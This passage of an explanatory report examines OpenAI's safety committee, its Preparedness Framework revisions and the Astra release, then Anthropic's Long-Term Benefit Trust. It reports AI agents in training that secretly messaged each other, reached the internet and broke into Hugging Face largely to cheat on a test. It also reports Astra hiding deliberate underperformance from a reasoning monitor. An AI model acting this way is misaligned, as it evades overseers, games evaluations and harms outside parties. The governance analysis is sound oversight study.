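| Changes to its powers | OpenAI's board decides | The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice |

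The committee's power over releases is clearer than it was in 2024, when OpenAI left it uncertain whether the committee could delay a release without the other directors. The memorandum gives this power to the committee and doesn't mention the other directors. The committee can also stop the release of a model that passes every test in OpenAI's framework, so it doesn't have to show that management broke a rule.

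The approval right could be broader still, but outsiders don't know what it covers. The memorandum leaves the details to a contract between the Foundation and the business. OpenAI had to give that contract to Bonta's office but has not published it. Releasing a new model presumably counts as an action on safety. It is less clear whether the committee must also approve a change to the Preparedness Framework, or the restart of a risky test.

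On safety and security, OpenAI's directors and the committee's members must now disregard shareholders' interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A breach would be hard to prove, because nobody can see what directors are thinking when they vote.

The agreements also changed Kolter's position. The committee's chair may sit only on the Foundation's board, so Kolter has no vote on the board that runs the business, though he may attend all its meetings. He lost some authority but became more independent, since he owes no duty to the business's shareholders. The other three members sat on both boards, so they had to disregard shareholders' interests when discussing a model's safety but consider them when discussing its price.

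Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, so Bonta has a way to enforce it. The advance-notice clause suggests that the Foundation can still change the committee's authority but must tell his office first.

A coalition of critics called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Much depended on whether the Foundation would act independently of a business whose board had nearly the same members. OpenAI did not respond to a request for details about how it would protect that independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

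### How Kolter has used the power

Kolter told the Associated Press a few days later that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

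The memorandum allows the committee to "require" safeguards, which is stronger than requesting them. Kolter may have been speaking loosely. The difference matters only if management refuses a request, and no refusal is publicly known.

He took a broad view of the committee's subject, including chatbots' effects on people's mental health as well as bioweapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The Preparedness Framework covers only very large harms, so on this view the committee can object to a release for reasons outside the framework.

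Six months later, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026, Kolter answered the question he had declined. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in an audit of how far OpenAI had kept its promises, and rated the company compliant on this promise.

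This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. It also suggests that requests for data delay more releases than formal objections do, so members need enough expertise to know what to ask for. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that barely affected the company. Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't specify which models were delayed, for how long or over what concerns.

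### What could the committee have known about the Hugging Face breach?

A power over releases does little about dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's remit also covers model development, but it could have acted on that only if someone had told it what was happening.

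OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, AI agents in training found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that stored software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. According to Not For Private Gain, staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

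The agents' activity knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed testing. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Within days the agents had set up another board, reached the internet again and broken into Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the attack, which Hugging Face had publicly disclosed four days earlier.

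So the warning got lost well below the board. The committee gets most of its information from management, which can't report what it hasn't understood. Someone on the security or safety teams may have told a director about the earlier incidents, but nobody has said so. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what the committee heard about them, and when.

After the breach, OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and on how they affected the work. OpenAI said the committee would also oversee the investigation, and that it planned to review the results with the committee afterwards. This account comes from the company, and the committee has published no findings of its own. Its chair had made no public comment on the incidents by September. TechCrunch asked OpenAI that month what Kolter thought of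 its approach to safety and got no answer, according to Sizov's Ukrainian version of the story (2026).

Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation, since directors can question managers more frankly in private. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the committee demanded any of the changes that followed.

Those changes included clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe automated alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Faster escalation should help the committee indirectly, because managers will know more. But OpenAI's August post doesn't mention the committee or explain when a warning must go to it.

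The committee also seems to have no staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business, although it had hired people to give out grants. The group had long opposed the restructuring, and its audit may have missed staff who aren't visible from outside. But the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, partly supported the group's concern when he testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

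The lack of staff would be fairly easy to fix. Under the California memorandum, the business must supply the Foundation with the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A full-time committee researcher could have read incident logs in June, which a director who attends meetings is unlikely to do.

### Safety moves under research

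The people who brief the committee were changing jobs that same summer. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

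The news came out on 10 July, while the agents were preparing to enter Hugging Face's systems. No published source connects the two events, and the first warnings had come several weeks earlier.

There is a sensible case for the merger. The breach began in research systems that lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, and a manager in charge of both research and safety could have imposed them. But the same manager now answers for research progress and for the concerns that might slow it down. If Glaese settles a disagreement between the two sides before the committee meets, directors may never learn of it. They can still speak to Jain and her colleagues directly, as OpenAI promised in 2024, but they have to know there is something to ask about.

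A second reorganization is in dispute. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, set out both accounts, which agree that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says all of them report to Jain, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

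Whether that is still a team depends partly on how the word is defined. Constantin objected that no single team could see the whole picture any more. If so, Jain would be the obvious person for the committee to ask for an overall view. She had been in her post for only a few weeks, and the committee's next decisions were about Astra, the first OpenAI model rated Critical.

### Paul Christiano joins

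On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, would join its board and the committee. He can vote on both but, like Kolter, is only an observer on the business's board. He became the committee's fifth member, alongside Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. No later change had become public by early December.

The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for OpenAI's promise to keep a second Foundation director off the business's board. Christiano clearly meets Delaware's version of the promise. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, but there is no public sign that Bonta's office reads it that way.

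Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise because of his role on the committee. On the committee, he can still examine any OpenAI model.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warned that these were subjective estimates meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

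Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then help produce the next, and systems far more capable than humans could follow within months. He also argued that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach them to evade human control and hide what they have done. He thought the recent incidents showed that this was no longer just a theory. OpenAI's own investigation partly supports him, because it found that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face largely to cheat on a test.

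Christiano has spent much of his career on the kind of misbehaviour involved in the July incident. Kolter is best known for his work on a related but different problem, how attackers get around a model's safeguards. The committee now has Christiano to question OpenAI's researchers about how they train their models, and Kolter to question them about how well the finished models withstand attacks. Christiano can also judge whether a test result answers the directors' question.

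Christiano has only one vote in five, though, and he joined after some of the year's hardest decisions, including OpenAI's release of Astra the week before. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members, the board and the company's leaders took these dangers. He also advised everyone else to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sound standard, but outsiders can't yet apply it to the committee.

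### The three dismissals

Less than a month after Christiano joined, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal story of 1 October relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking trust.

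The three then wrote an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied knowingly going beyond their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, while it helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In the letter, they acknowledged that policies for such an investigation were "being developed in real time". Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message through access to an executive's email that she had asked the IT department to remove.

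Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported OpenAI's fuller reply on 9 October. The company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

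There isn't enough public evidence to settle this. OpenAI has not described the information or the rules, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. Both sides could be partly right if the three acted in good faith but broke a poorly explained rule.

Korbak and colleagues also write that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and believed that they supported it. The letter doesn't name the directors, who may not have been on the committee. But at least one safety researcher had been able to talk to board members directly, which can correct an incomplete briefing, and he no longer works at the company.

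The authors feared that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is plausible, since employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will tend to say less than the rules permit. But the authors had just lost their jobs, and no survey or statement from the remaining staff confirms their fear. OpenAI could reduce the danger by publishing its rules on outside contacts, as the letter asked. The committee could tell employees how to reach it in confidence, if it hasn't already done so. It has made no known public reply to the letter.

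The authors had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but this did not happen either. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organizations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

It is less certain how much the assessors will be able to see. Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Even limited access could help Kolter and Christiano, as long as the assessors can take their findings to the committee without going through management first.

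## Did the changes alter the review of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025, and in August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the second. Of the four committee members who could review the second version, only Adam D'Angelo had been a director when the first came out. The procedure for changing the framework barely changed in that time, and neither version records what the directors thought of the framework.

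### How a revision happens

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, set out how it could be revised. Any team that wanted a change had to submit the proposed wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, assessed the proposal. The group's chair sent it to the chief executive with suggested next steps, and sent a copy to the board. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, which the board could reverse.

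Version 2 has a shorter procedure for changing the framework. The Safety Advisory Group still makes a recommendation and the chief executive still decides, but OpenAI no longer specifies who may propose a change or what evidence must come with it. OpenAI also added a promise to review the framework at least once a year.

OpenAI followed with its legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the new document supplements version 2 rather than replacing it.

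| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | The Preparedness team or any other team | No rule | The Safety Advisory Group, executives, and the heads of safety, preparedness, security, compliance and legal |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the case and sends it on with suggested next steps | Reviews the change and makes a recommendation | May propose changes |
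| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Legal department runs the process; no rule on who approves |
| What directors receive | The case itself, monthly reports and other documents, all without asking | "Visibility into processes", and reports if they require them | Material updates, "for oversight" |
| What directors may reverse | Any decision | Any decision | No separate rule |

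Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework leaves unchanged the sentence that lets the board reverse a decision, but it omits two promises OpenAI made in 2023. One was to give the board a monthly report from the Preparedness team on test results, forecasts and newly emerging risks. The other was to consult the board about who sat on the Safety Advisory Group. Directors can only reverse decisions they know about, and without the monthly report they are promised less information. Version 2's change log describes the new governance text as a clarification and doesn't mention either omission.

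The practical loss may have been small, because the Safety and Security Committee already received briefings on major releases. But those briefings are tied to releases, while the monthly report was also supposed to cover models still in development. The directors might have learned of the early warnings of the Hugging Face breach from such a report, unless the people writing it misunderstood the warnings as the managers did.

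### What the Safety Advisory Group can do

The Safety Advisory Group does most of the detailed review. For each model the framework covers, the group reads a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. It then recommends release, asks for more tests or proposes stronger protections.

The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous capability could lead to a catastrophe, and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. But OpenAI stated in both versions that its leaders can act without the group, so the group can't "filibuster" a decision by withholding its advice.

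In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Version 2 doesn't name her or the other members, so outsiders can follow changes on the committee much more easily than changes in the staff group that advises management.

### What changed in April 2025

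The most noticeable change was that OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. In 2023 it had planned to rate models on how well they could change people's minds. A model would be rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The persuasion category contributed to o1-preview's Medium rating.

OpenAI said it would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. It concluded that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with the rest through its rules on how models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

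This is a reasonable way to handle ordinary propaganda. It is less convincing for the old Critical level, because a society would struggle to organize a response if a model could talk its members into almost anything. Even if OpenAI thought such a model was very unlikely, it could have kept a test in case it was wrong.

OpenAI has since brought back part of the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, and there is no sign that the committee asked for the change.

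The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival was also new. It applies only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and OpenAI must share information showing that its own safeguards are still better than the rival's.

These conditions would make the clause hard to use casually, but OpenAI didn't make the committee responsible for checking them. Presumably the usual procedure applies, so the chief executive would decide whether a competitor's behaviour justifies weaker safeguards at OpenAI. Anthropic's board and its Trust must both approve when the company relies heavily on a similar argument. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra in August and early September 2026.

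Other changes made the framework stricter or more thorough. In the 2023 version, one way for a model to be rated Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever be shown to do. Version 2 changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can reach the threshold sooner. OpenAI also gave AI self-improvement its own category.

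The method for judging safeguards also changed. Under the beta, staff repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities on the model with its safeguards switched on, and OpenAI could release it only if the result was medium or lower. OpenAI later decided this method was flawed. Under version 2, staff list the ways a catastrophe could happen, match safeguards to each one, and measure how well those safeguards work. The chief executive then decides whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This should assess the danger more accurately, but "sufficiently" leaves more to judgement than a medium score did, which makes an independent reviewer more valuable.

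### What critics noticed

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "overall happy" with the update, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks, because a determined attacker might train a model that way. Version 2 mentions such training only as an example of what OpenAI would do if it planned to publish a model's weights.

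The text supports Adler's claim that OpenAI narrowed its promise "quietly". In the change log, OpenAI describes this part of the revision as "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities, and doesn't mention the narrowing. An attentive reviewer comparing the two versions would have found the difference, as Adler did on the day of publication. The committee may have found it too and accepted OpenAI's reasons.

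Critics also worried that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests. Obsolete cited a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Version 2 provides for faster testing by using automated tests for every covered model, with slower studies by human experts when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI argued that it needed tests it could repeat often because it was releasing models more often. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and disputed that the criticism was fair.

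OpenAI has disclosed little about how the committee handled the revision. Neither the text of version 2 nor its change log mentions a review or vote by the committee or the board. The only contributor the spokesperson identified to Obsolete was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had stepped down as head of preparedness about three weeks before publication.

If version 2 was the "integrated" launch framework promised in September 2024, the committee must have approved it, but OpenAI doesn't make that connection in the document.

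### Who could have reviewed each decision

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Release of Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The whole board: Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | The committee: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | The same four |
| Authority | Could reverse any decision | Could delay a release, possibly only with the full board, which could reverse any decision | Could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's thresholds |
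| Independence | No employees, but two owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman | No employees, but two had business interests close to OpenAI's | Much the same, though Kolter had no vote on the business's board |
| Expertise | No AI safety specialist | Kolter | Kolter; Christiano joined six days later |
| Information | Monthly reports promised | Briefings on major releases, other reports on request | Also briefings on restrictions in research systems |
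| Time in post | Under three weeks for two of the three | At least eight months | At least two years |

The committee of 2025 was better equipped to review the framework than the board of 2023. Taylor and Summers had been directors for 19 days when OpenAI published the framework's beta, and they also had to recruit a new board and oversee an investigation of Altman's dismissal. It was unreasonable to expect them to question a technical document closely. By April 2025, Kolter knew both the subject and the company, and he had colleagues who understood security and law.

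The text of Version 2 is not enough to tell whether Kolter or Nakasone influenced it. It deals at length with jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and Kolter is best known for his research on them. It also has two pages on security controls, which was Nakasone's field. But OpenAI employs many people who work on these problems and would have written about them anyway. No published draft shows what the text looked like before the committee saw it, if the committee did see it.

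### The decision to release Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested the framework harder than any earlier launch. Four weeks before, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

At that level, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must protect against people misusing the model and against the model acting on its own.

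OpenAI had good evidence for the rating. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which Astra received a widely used browser's source code and an instruction to break into it. Human experts supervised but gave no advice. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

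Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, management could have used that failure to argue for a lower rating. It chose the stricter rating, which brought the company extra cost and delay.

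It is less clear that OpenAI took the next step the framework required. On 7 August it paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls, and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that it specified the necessary controls the same day and so had no further duty to stop. Outsiders can't easily check the second argument, because version 2 lists example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones.

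The two-week training pause doesn't show whether the changes altered the review either. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach. It kept its largest training run paused for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before confirming the Critical rating.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had not promised this, but it did not make the update in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and OpenAI released Astra under the old text.

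### A question for an expert reviewer

The most difficult judgement concerned monitoring. OpenAI protects against misbehaviour partly with a system that monitors a model's written reasoning and actions. According to the system card, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning.

In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's cases but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

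Under version 2, the case for a model's safeguards must hold even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed Astra to evade the monitors in most of these experiments, and that Astra was much less inclined to misbehave than Sol in other tests. When Astra attacked a decoy system on OpenAI's instructions, a monitor that could also see its actions caught it every time. OpenAI treats the model's good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as its second.

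These answers may be good enough, but they rely on tests of Astra's behaviour, and a model that can secretly underperform may also be able to behave well only during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined Astra's ability to evade monitoring but had too little time to finish testing its behaviour on long tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Before the launch, a reviewer with Kolter's knowledge could have asked for that warning and for more time for the institute.

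Kolter also had a possible conflict of interest. Gray Swan, which he was advising when he became chair, tested how well Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. If he still advised Gray Swan, he was again in a position to review results from a company he worked with.

### What the committee is known to have done

The system card attributes the decision on Astra's safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination", which is the procedure in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, which explain the rating, the pauses and the new safeguards, don't mention the Safety and Security Committee. The launch post for o1 in 2024 did mention a review by the committee.

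OpenAI had said in July that it was briefing the committee regularly on its new research restrictions, so the members probably knew a good deal about Astra. The agreement with California gave them the power to stop the release, which they evidently didn't use. The public record doesn't show whether they examined the evidence and agreed with management, obtained changes in August that OpenAI announced as its own, or did very little.

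### Stronger, unchanged or out of sight

The best evidence that review became stronger is Kolter's testimony that the committee's requests had delayed some releases. The board of December 2023 isn't known to have delayed any. The committee also has more authority and experience than that board did, and OpenAI took expensive precautions with Astra. For example, it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But the company doesn't attribute any of these precautions to the committee, and its staff had their own reasons to be careful after the breach.

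The written rules suggest that the process for changing the framework itself has changed little. The chief executive decided on such changes in 2023 and still does, and the board is not publicly known to have reversed any of these decisions. A better committee might still make management more careful, because staff who expect questions from Kolter will prepare for them. That effect would not appear in the rules, and might not appear in any published document.

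Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, took a similar view of the committee after the 2025 restructuring. He told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice and that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, but could otherwise be just words on paper. "I think we don't know which one of those we're in yet," he said. Calvin left the question open even though he is one of OpenAI's sharper critics and the company had subpoenaed him during its dispute with Elon Musk.

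Kolter has since answered part of Calvin's question in his testimony, but there is no similar evidence about the framework. The committee may have improved version 2 a great deal, but readers couldn't tell because OpenAI publishes only the finished text.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework announced in August gives the committee another opportunity to review it, the first since Christiano became a member. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organizations and share more of what it learned, but it gave no timetable and didn't say whether the committee would vote. Version 2 of the framework doesn't require a vote. The agreement with California may require one, depending on the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the business.

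## Who has served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and why did they leave?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are among the outsiders who oversee the company's safety policy. Nine people have been trustees since September 2023, and five of them have left. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only founding member who remains. The Trust has five seats, but all were filled for only about the first three months.

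### How trustees get their seats

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first major funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to improve the legal design and look for members. Anthropic says its board spent a year searching for and interviewing candidates before choosing the first five trustees. It wanted thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits and where the technology was heading.

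Before trustees elect a new member, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The company's outside lawyers described this rule as a form of accountability in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The rule gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive, a say in who joins the body that elects most of his board. The lawyers don't mention a veto, and no dispute over a candidate has become public.

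Anthropic's founders seem to meet candidates for the Trust. When Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine was joining, he mentioned conversations with Amodei, his sister Daniela, the company's president, and the Trust's team. Sam Altman has a more direct role at OpenAI because the Safety and Security Committee is part of a board on which he votes.

The one-year terms are meant to make trustees regularly reconsider whether each colleague should stay. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who contributes little, but they could also make it easy to drop one who is inconvenient, especially if Anthropic's right to be consulted covers renewals, which is unclear from the lawyers' description. Some trustees have stayed much longer than a year, including Shah, who has served for more than three.

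Trustees aren't allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, so the company pays them only for their time and service, as it explained when Ben Bernanke joined. This rule matters more as the company grows. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so someone who owned a ten-thousandth of it would have had almost $100 million at stake in decisions such as whether to delay a model. A trustee's fee doesn't increase when a product launches early, though it might make the trustee reluctant to lose the position.

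The lawyers also said that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly excessive expense. Anthropic can go to court to enforce the terms of the Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers didn't mention anyone who could do so on behalf of the public.

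For three years, outsiders had to rely on summaries like these. On 7 October 2026 loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the trust agreement was still unpublished and might contain further rules about choosing trustees. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement on 26 October with its application to sell shares to the public, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. All nine trustees had joined by then, the last five days earlier.

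### The nine trustees

| Trustee | Served | Main work | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | September to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | September 2023 to April 2024 | AI safety researcher | New job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | "Concluded" her term |
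| Zach Robinson | September 2023 to January 2026 | Head of effective altruism organizations | "Concluded" his term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Since September 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still serving |
| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Lawyer and former judge | Became an Anthropic executive |
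| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economist, former head of the US Federal Reserve | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist | Still serving |

Matheny and Christiano both left because their other work could conflict with overseeing Anthropic. Matheny's organization, RAND, advises governments on AI, and the rules it recommends could help or hurt Anthropic. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid any potential conflict of interest. Christiano left to lead AI safety at the government institute that would test AI developers' models, and he could hardly oversee Anthropic at the same time.

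Anthropic gave less explanation for the two departures of January 2026, announcing that Bahl and Robinson had concluded their terms (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee's term lasts one year and both had served for more than two, so their colleagues must have renewed them before, and the end of a term doesn't by itself explain why they left. Nobody has said publicly whether either wanted to continue.

Both left on good terms, at least in public. Bahl praised how seriously Anthropic's leaders approached safety, and Robinson said their commitment had endured as the company grew. People usually say kind things in a farewell notice that the company publishes, so these statements are weak evidence of their private views. Still, there is no sign of a quarrel like the one on OpenAI's board in 2023, and none of the five departures is known to have followed a disagreement over safety.

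### How many seats stood empty?

Counting the trustees serving at the end of each month is one way to measure the gaps. Five seats over the 39 months from September 2023 to November 2026 make 195 "seat-months". The table shows how many were vacant.

| Period | What changed at the start | Months | Trustees | Empty seat-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2023 | Founding members | 3 | 5 | 0 |
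| December 2023 to March 2024 | Matheny left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| April 2024 to May 2025 | Christiano left | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| June to December 2025 | Fontaine joined | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| January to June 2026 | Bahl and Robinson left, Cuéllar joined | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| July 2026 | Bernanke joined | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| August and September 2026 | Cuéllar left | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| October and November 2026 | Stubbs joined | 2 | 4 | 2 |
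| Total | | 39 | | 58 |

The vacancy rate is about 30% (58 out of 195), and it will be almost the same at the end of December 2026 (59 out of 200) if nobody joins or leaves before then. The Trust has had an average of three and a half members.

Nearly half of the empty seat-months come from the 14 months between Christiano's departure and Fontaine's arrival. That was a long time for Bahl and Shah, who each ran a large organization, to share the trust's work with Robinson.

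In the summer of 2026, Anthropic expected to add one more trustee, which would have brought the Trust back to five for the first time since 2023, according to Yang's Chinese-language report on Bernanke's appointment (2026). Cuéllar left within weeks, so two seats were open. Stubbs then filled one of them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed no fifth trustee up to 10 November, when the company began presenting its share sale to investors, and none is known to have joined by early December.

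The Trust keeps all its legal powers when a seat is empty, so three trustees can elect directors as validly as five. A smaller group may also find it easier to meet and decide. But there are fewer people to read the same reports, and each has more influence. If decisions need only a simple majority, two people could have settled any question before the Trust for 22 of the 39 months.

There may be good reasons why appointments have been slow. Anthropic took a year to find the first five trustees, and trustees can't have a financial interest, which rules out many experts who work for AI companies or own shares in them. Another difficulty, judging by the departures of Matheny and Christiano, is that experts without a stake in Anthropic often advise or work for governments. Even so, the trustees had 18 months to replace Matheny before Fontaine joined.

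Between September 2024 and September 2026, the Trust lost three members and gained three, while OpenAI's committee lost none. Only two of the Trust's four current members, Shah and Fontaine, have served for more than six months.

### From AI safety and charity to security and economics

Three of the first five trustees ran charitable organizations. Bahl ran Evidence Action and Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, both of which work on health in poorer countries. Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US and later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have long seen advanced AI as a danger to humanity.

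Christiano was the only one who did technical research on AI safety. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, began as a team at his Alignment Research Center. Matheny knew AI policy well and had worked on national security for the US government, so the trust had security experience before the later appointments.

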